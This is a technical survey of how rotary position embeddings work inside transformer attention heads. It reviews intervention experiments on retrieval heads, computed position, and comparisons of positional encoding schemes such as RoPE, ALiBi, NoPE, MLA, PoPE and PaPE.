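A rotary model can also locate the start of a sequence without a causal mask, by using the distance to a start token. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced this process in ESM2-8M, a six-layer protein model with eight million parameters. Its tokens are amino acids, and each can attend to all the others.

Cells begin nearly all proteins with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model ranked methionine first in 57 of 63 test sequences. Methionine ranked second in the other six, which repeated a single amino acid. The researchers then tested 500 proteins that begin with a different amino acid, and the model still predicted methionine for most of them. The model therefore relied more on position than on the rest of the sequence.

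In the final step, head 8 in the last layer attends almost entirely to the start token and passes on information that favours methionine. The start token's key and value are nearly the same wherever the hidden amino acid is, so the information about position must be in the query. To confirm this, Jedryszek and Crook hid an amino acid further along the sequence, where the model normally never predicted methionine. They then gave head 8 the complete query from a run with the first amino acid hidden, and the model predicted methionine in 93% of cases. When they copied only the query's content and kept the later position's rotation, the figure was 34%, and when they changed only the rotation, it was 1%.

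The content of the query therefore already contained a signal for "first position". To find its source, the researchers again hid an amino acid further along and replaced the rotations in selected heads with those for the first position, leaving the sequence unchanged. A search added earlier heads one at a time, choosing those that did most to restore the methionine prediction:

| Heads given first-position rotations | Methionine predicted |
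|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Final head only | 0.7% |
| Final head and 1 earlier head | 6.3% |
| Final head and 3 earlier heads | 40.7% |
| Final head and 5 earlier heads | 71.6% |
| Final head and 12 earlier heads | 79.3% |
| Final head and all 60 heads in layers 1, 4 and 5 | 88.8% |

Several earlier heads produce the signal together. When the hidden amino acid is in first position, most of the 12 heads attend more strongly to the start token and copy information from it. For most of them, changing only the rotation reproduced this preference, but one head in layer 4 depended mainly on content. The result in the table depends on the copied information. When the researchers deleted what the earlier heads took from the start token, the rate fell from 79.3% to 1.8%.

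With RoPE removed at the hidden token, the full model still predicted methionine only at the first position, because other parts of the model favour other amino acids at later positions. That test alone would have made the rotation look unimportant. When Jedryszek and Crook isolated the methionine circuit from those other parts, it predicted methionine at 41% of later positions with RoPE and at all of them without it.

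This is one prediction in a very small model, and nobody has shown that language models build the same signal. But rotary language models also have start tokens and heads that respond to particular offsets, which are the components they would need to build it.

### When position looks like content

In the protein model's final head, the query arrow in the fastest plane averages 1.14 in length at the first position and 0.15 at the eleventh. Rotation cannot change an arrow's length, so earlier layers must have caused this difference. Yet an analyst who attributes length to content and only rotation to position would classify the difference as content.

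Jedryszek and Crook attribute 39% of the change in the head's score to the query's length and 61% to its direction, although the share for length ranges from 15% to 62% depending on the reference point. The direction depends on the query's content as well as the rotation, so the 61% does not measure the effect of RoPE alone.

The same mistake is possible with slow or unrotated planes. Suppose the query in an unrotated plane is 1 and the key at position $j$ is $-10/j$. The plane contributes −5 to the score of the token at position 2, −1 at position 10 and −0.1 at position 100. This reduces the head's attention to early tokens regardless of their content, but a plot of contributions by frequency would make it look like a content match. The plane would even count as purely symbolic under Urrutia and colleagues' definition, because its formula contains no rotation.

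Models may also compute other kinds of position. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, suggests that a model could represent the number of the current sentence or paragraph, and calls such signals emergent positional embeddings. Lequeu and colleagues found a related signal, which tracks how far a token is through its sentence. In layers two to four of their six-layer models, probes explained 67 to 80% of the variance in this measure, whichever encoding the model used. In a variant that stores words and absolute positions separately, this information was entirely in the part for words, so the distinction between position and content is not sharp for a signal like this.

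### Checking for computed position

A probe can test whether a head's inputs contain position. To support a claim about one head, it is best to probe that head's own queries and keys, since the head may not use much of the residual stream. The probe also needs to be tested on tokens it wasn't trained on, because it may have only memorised which tokens tend to appear where. Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4. On untrained models, probes that used the full vectors did poorly, while probes that used only the similarity between vectors did well.

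A successful probe shows that position information is present, but not that any head uses it. Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicted position from the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B. This reduced the absolute-position effect in the attention scores by only 3%, whereas switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%. The heads must get most of their position information from somewhere other than the direction the probe found.

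Another check is to shift the position numbers while keeping the text the same, as Sinha and colleagues did. In GPT-2, this can reveal a dependence on the position vectors. In a rotary model, the shift leaves the attention scores unchanged by construction. The mask also allows the same number of earlier tokens as before, so any position the model computes from them stays the same. When Jedryszek and Crook shifted queries and keys together in the final head, the result changed by less than 0.00002. This test confirms that the rotation is relative, but it cannot rule out that the model computes position from the earlier tokens.

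Shifting only the queries is more informative because it changes the distance that the rotation represents. In the protein model, the preference for methionine rose and fell about every six tokens as the researchers shifted the final head's query. This matches the period of the fastest-rotating plane and shows that the head's rotation affects the prediction. The result does not show how position information entered the rest of the query.

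To test for computed position in a causal rotary model, a researcher can insert unrelated text between the start token and a passage. The offsets within the passage stay the same, so if the score between two of its words changes, their unrotated queries or keys must have changed. The content of the inserted text could also cause this change, so the test needs many different insertions at each of several lengths. If the score still changes on average, and the change varies with the insertion's length, that is evidence that the head uses computed position.

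## Testing a positional explanation by intervention

To test whether a model relies on a head in the way an explanation describes, researchers change the model and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Probes and attention patterns don't show this reliance. Researchers ran such tests when they replaced positional heads with fixed patterns and when they swapped rotations in the protein model.

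Suppose certain heads find a distant fact by matching words in their slowly rotating planes. If so, removing those planes should harm performance on tasks that need the fact, removing the same number of other planes should do less harm, and performance on unrelated tasks should hardly change. A researcher states these predictions first, then removes the planes and, for comparison, makes a change of the same size to randomly chosen heads or planes. Repeating the test on longer texts shows whether the explanation holds beyond the text lengths it was based on.

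A precise prediction is unlikely to come true by chance. When Hengyu Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time in Pythia-410M, the most affected of the 384 heads was, as predicted, the strongest previous-token head. A random guess would have had a 1 in 384 chance of picking it. But most other strong previous-token heads showed almost no effect, probably because several heads do the same job, so a null result for one head is weak evidence against an explanation.

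For a rotary head, the most direct test changes the rotation and leaves the queries and keys alone. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* used this test to examine why the first token attracts so much attention. The researchers gave that token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. If the original rotation were the main cause, attention to the first token should have dropped sharply, but in five models it did not.

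*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) applies a similar test to models that control robots, where attention can concentrate on the first and last of 50 action tokens. One condition removes the rotation, and another gives the two end positions to the tokens in the middle. In the second condition, attention should move to the middle if it follows the rotation and stay at the ends if it follows the tokens themselves. The test also removes the rotation from earlier layers, because those layers may already have added position information to the queries and keys.

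### Removing whole heads

Retrieval heads copy information from far back in a text. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested them by hiding a passphrase of five random characters in passages from old books and asking the model for it. A head counted as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight fell on the hidden sentence in more than 10% of samples.

In OLMo-2 7B, 87 of the 1,024 heads qualified. Setting their outputs to zero lowered the share of passphrases the model recalled from 1.00 to 0.00. Removing 87 other heads chosen at random left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered recall to 0.58, and removing random heads again had no effect.

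These results show that the selected heads matter for this task, although in Qwen the remaining heads can still partly perform it. The results don't show how the selected heads find the passphrase. To learn that, researchers have to remove parts of those heads.

### Removing planes inside the heads

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, proposed that fast planes help little with retrieval over long distances. Over such distances, a fast plane may have turned by any angle, so it cannot reliably raise a distant token's score. In a small experiment, they trained query and key vectors to match their partners at random positions. With RoPE, the vectors had small values in the fast planes, and removing those planes hardly changed the loss. This pattern did not appear without RoPE.

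They then gave three language models questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. In the retrieval heads, they zeroed the first or last 16 or 32 of the 128 coordinates, assuming an order from fast to slow. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Coordinates zeroed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| First 16 (fast) | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
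| First 32 (fast) | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Last 16 (slow) | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| Last 32 (slow) | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

In two of the models, the damage depended on how far the answer was from the question. Zeroing the last 16 coordinates cut Llama's accuracy from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, the furthest from the question, but did not reduce it when the answer was in the last. The pattern was milder in OLMo, while Qwen's accuracy dropped to about 20% wherever the answer was.

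Chiang and Yogatama did not compare these changes with zeroing random coordinates, so Bayram added that control. The next table shows recall in OLMo-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens, after zeroing coordinates in the 30 strongest retrieval heads at once:

| Coordinates zeroed per head, of 128 | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
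| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

With 32 coordinates zeroed, recall was about 0.18, compared with 0.98 for the random control. Zeroing the 16 fastest coordinates had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. Zeroing the 16 slowest in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 2.17 to 2.19, so the damage was largely specific to retrieval.

The random control is an imperfect match, however. The 32 slowest coordinates make up 16 complete planes. If the random coordinates were drawn one at a time, the 32 would fall in about 28 planes, and zeroing them would remove only about four of those planes completely. Zeroing randomly chosen whole planes would be a fairer comparison.

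The effect was larger in Qwen2.5 7B, where zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates in 30 heads left recall at 0.31 on average over three runs. It was also less specific, since perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 10% and the same change in other heads lowered recall to 0.92. In one run on texts of 8,192 tokens, recall fell to 0.22, compared with 0.28 at 4,096 tokens in the matching run.

Bayram finds an effect in the same direction in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, but does not claim that its size is comparable across models. Most results for these three models come from single runs, and all the tests use the passphrase task. Practical questions may require different heads or planes.

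### Mistakes that change the result

A program may store a plane's two coordinates apart. In the models that Bayram first compared, coordinate $j$ is paired with coordinate $j+64$, so the last 64 stored coordinates include one from every plane. Zeroing them to remove the slower half of the planes would instead damage all 64.

Removing half a plane also changes how the rest of it works. Suppose the query and key arrows have length 1 and point at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after rotation. If only their first coordinates remain, the plane contributes

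$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta=\tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\beta)+\tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\beta)$$

The first term depends on the distance between the tokens, as usual, but the second depends on the sum of their positions. The intervention has therefore made the head depend on absolute position. Chiang and Yogatama mention the storage problem in a footnote, and Bayram sorted the coordinates by frequency before choosing any.

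Large values can suggest which coordinates to test, but they don't establish which ones matter. When Bayram zeroed the 16 coordinates with the largest query weights in OLMo-2's retrieval heads, recall stayed at 1.00. However, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes research in which disturbing unusually large values in queries and keys badly harmed performance on tasks that depend on the text.

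Bayram also compared the average size of the query weights in retrieval heads and other heads. Retrieval heads had larger weights in OLMo-2 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5. In Llama 2, a test that compared heads only within layers found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.43). A test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, but heads in the same layer share their inputs, so they are not independent.

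An intervention on too few heads can miss a real effect. Zeroing 16 coordinates in one OLMo-2 head at a time left recall at 1.00 for each of the 30 heads. In larger groups, the number of heads determined the result. The table shows how much lower recall was with the slowest eighth of the coordinates zeroed than with the fastest eighth:

| Model | About 30% of retrieval heads | 50–60% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
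| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.045 | 0.585 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.69 |

A researcher who stopped at 30 heads would have concluded that Mistral doesn't use its slow planes for retrieval.

The detection method also affects which heads are chosen. Bayram's second detector feeds the model the correct passphrase and measures how much each head attends from those tokens back to the hidden sentence. Of the heads that either detector selected, 22% were on both lists in Qwen2.5 7B and 47% in OLMo-2.

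In Mistral, relying on the first detector would have been misleading because it apparently left many of the important heads in the control group. Zeroing slow coordinates in half of the heads it selected lowered recall by 0.14, while the same change in the control heads lowered recall to zero. In a second run, recall dropped by 0.205 with the selected heads and was 0.585 with the control heads. When the second detector chose the heads, the change eliminated recall, while control recall stayed at 1.00.

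### What zeroing a plane cannot show

Zeroing a plane removes its wave, $r\cos(\varphi-n\theta)$, including both the content match and any effect of distance. Stopping the rotation leaves $r\cos\varphi$, which keeps the content match and removes only the effect of distance.

Slow planes turn too little to carry much information about distance. Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on them because they encode long-range position, but zeroing them probably removed a content match instead. OLMo-2 has a base of 500,000, so the fastest of its 16 slowest planes turns by about 0.00005 radians per token. Over 4,096 tokens that is 0.22 radians, or 12 degrees, which changes the plane's contribution by at most about a fifth of its maximum. In Qwen2.5, the planes that Bayram zeroed turn by no more than about 0.02 radians over the same length.

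The distance pattern that Chiang and Yogatama found is compatible with this reading. Over short distances, somewhat faster planes also rotate only a little, so they could still match content after the slowest ones are removed.

Oka and colleagues ran the other kind of intervention. They stopped the slowest rotations in trained models, without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia texts of 4,096 tokens. In the table, the third column gives the angle that the fastest of the stopped planes would have turned over the whole text, calculated from the base:

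| Model | Base | Angle removed, in radians | Perplexity, all planes rotating | Slowest quarter stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 500,000 | 0.22 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Gemma | 10,000 | 4.1 | 2.52 | 81.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 4.1 | 2.54 | over 100 |
| Phi-3 Small | 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 2.84 | 46.36 |

In the first four models, stopping the planes from rotating did no harm where they hardly turned, but did severe damage where they turned by more than half a circle. Planes described as "slow" can therefore turn by very different amounts in different models, so the angle a plane turns through over the actual text is more informative than its rank. Phi-3 is an exception, because stopping its planes did damage even though they turned through only small angles. Oka and colleagues suggest that its sparse attention may be responsible, but with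 such small angles it is doubtful that the lost rotation caused the damage.

Unchanged perplexity in Llama 3 and Qwen3 doesn't prove that retrieval would still work, since Bayram's zeroing also barely affected OLMo-2's perplexity. The direct test would stop the slow rotations in the retrieval heads and repeat the passphrase task. If recall stayed high, retrieval would depend on the planes but not on their rotation.

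Damage from an intervention also shows only what a trained model depends on, which Hengyu Li distinguishes from what training tends to produce and from what is necessary. Removing a component from a trained model can destroy an ability that a model trained without that component would learn in another way. Li's two-layer models with learned position vectors still learned to continue patterns when each head's matching matrix was forced to be symmetric, but they took 2.9 times as long.

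### Counting back and matching letters

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the input. Urrutia and Sanchez Macias trained models on two tasks with the same structure, one based on positions and one on symbols, and predicted which would fail first on longer inputs.

In the number task, the last token is the number of places to go back. If that leads to another number, the model has to go back again from there, until it reaches a letter. In "C K T 2 1", the final 1 leads to the 2, and the 2 leads to K. In the letter task, each token is a pair, and its second letter is the first letter of the pair to look for. In "C2 K5 GC BG", the final BG leads to GC, which leads to the answer C2.

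The models had 12 layers with one rotary head each and trained on 17-token sequences that required one to four steps, or hops. Early in training, the heads' swap-based positional and symbolic scores were both high because attention was nearly uniform. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become pure, with one score high and the other low. The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

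The attention patterns show how the number model uses these heads. In "C K T 2 1", the token 2 first copies K from two places back. In a later layer, the token 1 copies K from the token 2. Each hop therefore needs another positional head, and symbolic heads then preserve the answer through the remaining layers. This explains why the model learned one-hop problems first and longer ones step by step. In the letter task, it learned all lengths at nearly the same time, because every problem needed the symbolic head in the last layer, which formed last.

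Urrutia and Sanchez Macias also showed how a single plane could carry out each operation. Counting back works like the one-plane solution to the index task: all keys are the same, and the number $m$ sets the query's starting angle. For matching letters, the keys of the $A$ letters are spread evenly around a circle, $\omega=2\pi/A$ apart, and the query points at the letter it needs. With arrows of length 1, the score of a token $n$ places back is

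$$s_{\text{count}}=\cos\bigl((n-m)\theta\bigr),\qquad s_{\text{match}}=\cos(a\omega+n\theta)$$

where $a$ is the number of steps between the token's letter and the one the query needs. The counting score peaks at $n=m$ whatever the token is. The matching score is high for the right letter as long as $n\theta$ stays small.

The trained number model looked similar. In the plane that contributed most to attention in one of its early layers, the keys lay close together and the queries fanned out by number. This visual match covers only one plane of one layer, but the rotation frequencies used in other layers also support it. The first four layers mainly used planes that turn by 0.87 to 1 radian per token, and a four-hop problem needs four counting steps. All but one of the later layers used planes more than a hundred times slower. The letter model mostly used slow planes throughout.

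### What happens on longer inputs

The two constructions lead to different predictions for longer inputs. Urrutia and Sanchez Macias define a head's discrepancy as the largest gap between its highest and second-highest scores on any input of length $n$. A small gap makes it hard for the head to single out the right token. They prove these limits:

$$\Delta_{\text{count}}(n)\le\min\Bigl\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\Bigr\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{match}}(n)\le 1-\cos(\omega-n\theta)$$

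The $n^2$ appears because at least two of the $n+1$ angles $0,\theta,2\theta,\dots,n\theta$ must lie within $2\pi/n$ of each other on the circle. Tokens at the two corresponding positions then get almost the same score, whatever the frequency. Rotating the plane more slowly doesn't help, because it makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Slower rotation does help with matching, and without rotation the limit stays at $1-\cos\omega$ for any length.

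The paper plots these limits with eight letters and frequencies of 0.8 for counting and 0.0027 for matching. At 17 tokens, the limits are 0.07 for counting and 0.26 for matching. At 100 tokens, they fall to 0.002 and 0.13.

To test the prediction, the researchers added symbols before the part of the sequence that contained the answer. The answer stayed at the same distance from the end, so the model could ignore the additions. The letter model remained more than 90% accurate up to 850 tokens, 50 times its training length, while the number model barely worked beyond the training length.

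The prediction was right about which model would fail first, but the formula does not give the length at which the letter model fails. With a frequency of 0.0027, a token with a neighbouring letter would match perfectly at about 291 places back, so a single plane should produce errors well before 850 tokens. The trained model has many planes, which can compensate for one another's errors.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes a related conflict within a single rotary head. If fast planes contribute too little to the score, the head cannot distinguish neighbouring positions, but if they contribute too much, which of two tokens it scores higher can change with distance. According to the theory, no balance avoids both problems beyond a certain length.

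Urrutia and Sanchez Macias also gave one-hop versions of the tasks to three commercial models, with reasoning turned off. Each cell gives accuracy on the number task, then on the letter task:

| Sequence length | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
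| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

GPT 5.4 gives the clearest comparison because it did equally well on both tasks at length 12, whereas the other two models were already much worse at counting. The selection of models also favoured matching, because the researchers excluded any that scored below 85% on the letter task at length 16 but set no minimum for the number task. Unlike in the small-model experiments, longer sequences could also require counting back further, which makes the number task itself harder.

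The results agree with the prediction that counting fails sooner than matching, but they cannot show that rotation is the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published these models' position encodings, and a model that doesn't use rotation might fail in the same way.

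## Comparing the schemes under equal conditions

Comparing GPT-2 with rotary models such as Llama and Gemma cannot show whether rotation itself makes attention easier to explain, because the models also differ in many other ways. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, while the smallest GPT-2 has 144. It was also trained on different data and longer texts, normalises its vectors differently, and shares keys within groups of four heads.

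### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, researchers train every model from scratch with the same data, size and training procedure, and change only the encoding. They repeat the training with several random seeds because chance affects which heads form. The number of models matters more than the number of heads, since all the heads in a model come from the same training run.

Hengyu Li's comparison of released models can establish little because it covers only seven. The previous-token heads of all three rotary models ranked higher on the rotation measure than those of the other four. But there are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, so even this perfect separation has a p-value of 1/35, or 0.029. The contrast also held among the three models with 64 coordinates per head, which makes head size an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out training data.

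The models should also perform about equally well, although equal performance doesn't mean that they have similar heads. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained the small GPT-2 design on Wikipedia text at five settings. At each setting, they multiplied the learned position vectors by a different factor before adding them to the token embeddings. They then gave the models a list of 500 tokens twice and counted the heads whose attention peaked on the token after the earlier copy. The induction score is the share of attention that goes to such tokens, averaged over these heads:

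| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| Induction heads, of 144 | 6 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Average induction score | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.0038 | 0.0055 |

Perplexity was almost the same at every setting, but the number of induction heads ranged from 6 to 25. At factors of 0.5 and above, larger factors gave fewer but stronger induction heads, so counting heads could lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring their strength. The counts also include very weak heads. At a factor of 0.5, the average score was no higher than an untrained model's 0.0007.

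Mistry and colleagues varied the strength of one encoding rather than comparing different types, and they report a single value for each setting. Training can also partly undo the factor's effect by lengthening or shortening the vectors. But the number of induction heads nearly doubled from a factor of 2 to a factor of 0.5, so a difference of that size between GPT-2 and a rotary model could have a cause other than rotation.

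### One head for the distance task

Gu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of encodings. They trained six-layer models with 16 heads per layer on artificial sequences, using five seeds. Each model used additive absolute vectors, T5's bias, ALiBi, RoPE, NoPE or, as a baseline, random position vectors. In the distance task, each sequence contains two trigger words, and the model has to predict how far apart they are. In the counting task, the model has to count how many words in the sequence belong to a set of 20 triggers, so their positions don't matter.

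RoPE learned the distance task fastest and reached the highest accuracy, about 93%. Absolute vectors came second, ALiBi did poorly, and T5's bias and NoPE failed. Gu and colleagues expected RoPE to do well because it lets a word change the effect of distance.

Gu and colleagues then zeroed the output of one head at a time. In the RoPE model, removing one first-layer head out of the model's 96 heads lowered accuracy on the distance task by about 60 points, while removing any other head had little effect. An eight-layer model gave the same result. They call this the single-head deposit pattern. It did not appear when a RoPE model learned the counting task.

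Most of their comparisons can't support their claim that the pattern is unique to RoPE. The NoPE model got only 3.5% of the distance questions right, so removing a head could not lower its score by more than 3.5 points. The model with T5's bias also failed the task, so its even spread of small losses is weak evidence of where it processes position. The model with absolute vectors did well enough for a useful comparison. It had several important heads in its early layers alongside unimportant ones, so position was less concentrated there than under RoPE.

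The task may also encourage concentration because it requires only one distance. Accuracy stayed close to its best when one or two heads used RoPE and the rest used NoPE. In some of these mixed models, the critical head was in the second or third layer. Language involves many positional relationships at once, and Thornton counted ten positional heads in Gemma 2, so researchers should not expect a language model to have only one.

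Gu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that RoPE causes the pattern. It concerns the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. Suppose one head has a stronger gradient than the others in the top layer, $L$. As training passes the gradient down to layer $l$, the head's lead grows:

$$\text{lead}_l\;\ge\;\text{lead}_L\prod_{k=l}^{L-1}\gamma_k,\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+\alpha_k}\,(1+\beta_k)$$

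Here $\alpha_k$ limits how much a layer can stretch or shrink the gradient, and $\beta_k$ is the boost in the favoured direction. If every $\gamma$ were 1.5, the lead in a six-layer model would be at least 7.6 times as large in the first layer as in the last. But the lead is certain to grow only if every $\gamma$ is above 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, that requires $\beta$ above 0.22, and the proof guarantees only that $\beta$ is not negative.

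The proof that gradients can cancel out under ALiBi relies on a batch of examples constructed for that purpose, and ordinary training data need not behave that way. The theory therefore offers a plausible mechanism for concentration under RoPE but does not show that concentration is inevitable.

### Does concentration make a model easier to explain?

Positional processing is easier to find when it is concentrated in fewer heads. In Gu and colleagues' RoPE model, a researcher can find the head that matters for the distance task with 96 ablations and then study it in detail. In the model with absolute vectors, the same search turns up several heads, and the researcher has to explain both what each one does and how they work together.

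Gu and colleagues nevertheless call the pattern a training bias rather than clean modularity. In their account, the first head to learn the relationship handles it from then on, so training no longer pushes the other heads to learn it. Rotary models that they trained to add up several distances also failed on sequences longer than those in training, even when training accuracy was nearly perfect. Gu and colleagues conclude that the critical head does not work as a reusable module for measuring distance.

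This experiment used newly trained models, so it does not test whether the original head could be reused. A head can be easy to explain even if training produced it by accident. But the failure on longer sequences is a reason not to describe the head simply as measuring distance, since that would imply it works at any length. The description would need to specify the range over which it holds.

A second experiment suggests that RoPE makes position harder to read from the residual stream. At each layer, Gu and colleagues removed either the absolute position vectors or random vectors of the same length. In the model with absolute vectors, removing the position vectors did more damage throughout the network than removing random ones. In a model with both absolute vectors and RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer. Gu and colleagues conclude that RoPE moves position out of the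 activations, where a probe can read it, and into the query and key weights.

The experiment directly shows only that later layers of the combined model no longer depended on the original position vectors. Those layers could still have used a transformed version of the vectors, as later heads in GPT-2 do.

Image models show a similar difference between the encodings. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that divide a picture into a grid of 196 patches. Four models used added position vectors and four used RoPE, which rotated half of the planes according to a patch's row and half according to its column.

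In each model with added vectors, a sparse autoencoder found about 20 position features among 3,840. Most were active in a band of one or two rows or columns. In one of these models, a probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time, but only 22.9% of the time after the researchers zeroed the position features. The models also relied on these features to classify images. Swapping the features between patches of the same image lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than swapping them between matching patches of different images.

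The autoencoders were less reliable in the RoPE models and found no comparable features there. But RoPE allowed a more exact intervention. When Mannes and colleagues stopped the row rotations in every layer, a probe could no longer identify a patch's row, but its accuracy for columns stayed within 7 points of normal. This test doesn't require training an autoencoder or labeling features. The autoencoder also misses some position information. When the researchers added back the part of each vector that it fails to reconstruct, the probe's accuracy rose to between 57% and 93%, even though the features were still zeroed.

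A rotary model can also recover position after an intervention. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six of twelve layers, the remaining layers rebuilt 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure, measured by how similar the vectors of nearby patches were. In the models with added vectors, position did not return after the researchers zeroed the features. A researcher who blocks position in only a few layers of a rotary model could therefore underestimate how much the model depends on it.

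Mannes and colleagues compared where spatial structure first appears in the only pair of models in the study that shared a training recipe. The model with added position vectors had this structure from the start, while the RoPE model built it up over the first few layers. The contrast in features comes from models that were trained differently. These models also have no causal mask, so the findings may not carry over to language models.

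One further model used both added position vectors and rotations. When its rotations were switched off, its classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though a probe identified exact positions slightly more often (88.6% of the time, up from 85.1%). A readable position signal can therefore be misleading, since the added vectors kept position readable but could not replace the rotations.

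### Designs that keep content and position apart

Several newer designs separate content from position more clearly than RoPE does. One of them is multi-head latent attention (MLA), the design behind DeepSeek's split heads. Gu and colleagues trained MLA models on their two tasks and give these accuracies:

| Design | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64 | 69.43 |
| MLA | 88.34 | 97.41 |
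| NoPE | 3.51 | 77.69 |

MLA did almost as well as RoPE at judging distance and far better at counting. On counting, the paper's results section describes RoPE as performing strongly and nearly matching the schemes without a positional bias, but its introduction describes RoPE as underperforming. The table supports the introduction, since RoPE is 8 points behind NoPE.

In the MLA model, no single head was essential for the distance task. The unrotated part of each score is easier to read than the rotated part, but an analyst has more heads to examine. The comparison also changes more than the encoding, because MLA compresses queries and keys, and the settings list 16 nominal heads but only 8 actual ones. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy and the effect of removing heads, but not whether the two parts of the score were easier to explain.

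Other designs separate the two by assigning them to different heads. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes NAPE, in which some heads use ALiBi and others NoPE. The paper also compares attention patterns under ALiBi, NoPE and RoPE in models that replace softmax with α-entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. ALiBi heads consistently favoured recent tokens and varied little. On average, RoPE heads attended to similar positions to NoPE heads, which weakly favoured earlier tokens. It was therefore easier to predict where ALiBi heads would attend, as one would expect from their built-in penalty on distant tokens.

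PoPE, the polar-coordinate scheme of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, lets words set only the lengths of the arrows. For a token $n$ places back, the score is

$$s=\sum_c \mu^{q}_c\,\mu^{k}_c\,\cos(n\theta_c-\delta_c)$$

The lengths $\mu$ are always positive, and the angle $\delta_c$ is the same for all words. At any distance, a wave therefore either raises every word's score or lowers every word's score. Under RoPE, the same wave can raise one word's score and lower another's.

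A word can still change which of two distances scores higher in a PoPE head, by making some waves larger than others. Suppose a head has one wave that turns by 1 radian per token and another that turns by 0.1, both with $\delta=1$. The faster wave peaks one token back and the slower one ten tokens back. A word that gives them heights of 4 and 1 scores 4.6 at one token back and −2.6 at ten. A word that gives them heights of 1 and 8 scores 6.0 and 7.1, so the farther distance now scores higher. An analyst can tell where each wave peaks without knowing the words, but needs the words to work out the total score at each distance.

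Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with RoPE and PoPE. Apart from a plot of how long the query and key vectors are at each frequency, they measured only performance. In models with 124 million parameters, RoPE concentrated the long vectors in a few frequencies, while PoPE spread them over the whole range and used the fast frequencies in every layer except the first. So although each wave is simpler in PoPE than in RoPE, a PoPE head probably has more waves that matter.

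A third approach goes back to adding position. Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026), in *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, designed a scheme called PaPE for images, video and other visual data. Its score is a sum of separate terms for distance, direction and content:

$$s_{ij}=\underbrace{a_i\cdot(\Delta r_{ij})^2}_{\text{distance}}+\underbrace{b_i\cdot\Delta r_{ij}}_{\text{direction}}+\underbrace{q_i\cdot k_j}_{\text{content}}$$

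Here $\Delta r_{ij}$ is computed from the relative position of the two tokens, and the square applies to each coordinate. The attending token determines $b_i$ and $a_i$, and $a_i$ is always negative. The attended token affects only the content term, so moving it from one given position to another changes its score by the same amount whichever token it is.

In text, which has one dimension, the two positional terms would add up to a single parabola. Two numbers would then describe how distance affects a word's attention, whichever words it attends to, while a two-dimensional image needs five. In one of the paper's illustrations, a patch showing a dog's eye attends towards the bottom right, and its attention fades with distance.

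Øhrstrøm and colleagues call this separation valuable for analysing models, although it was not one of their design goals. It did not reduce accuracy in their image classification experiment, where PaPE reached 80.6% and RoPE 80.3% at the training resolution. On images more than four times as wide and as tall, PaPE reached 74.9% and RoPE 42.3%. These results are evidence that PaPE performs well, but not that people can explain its heads more accurately.

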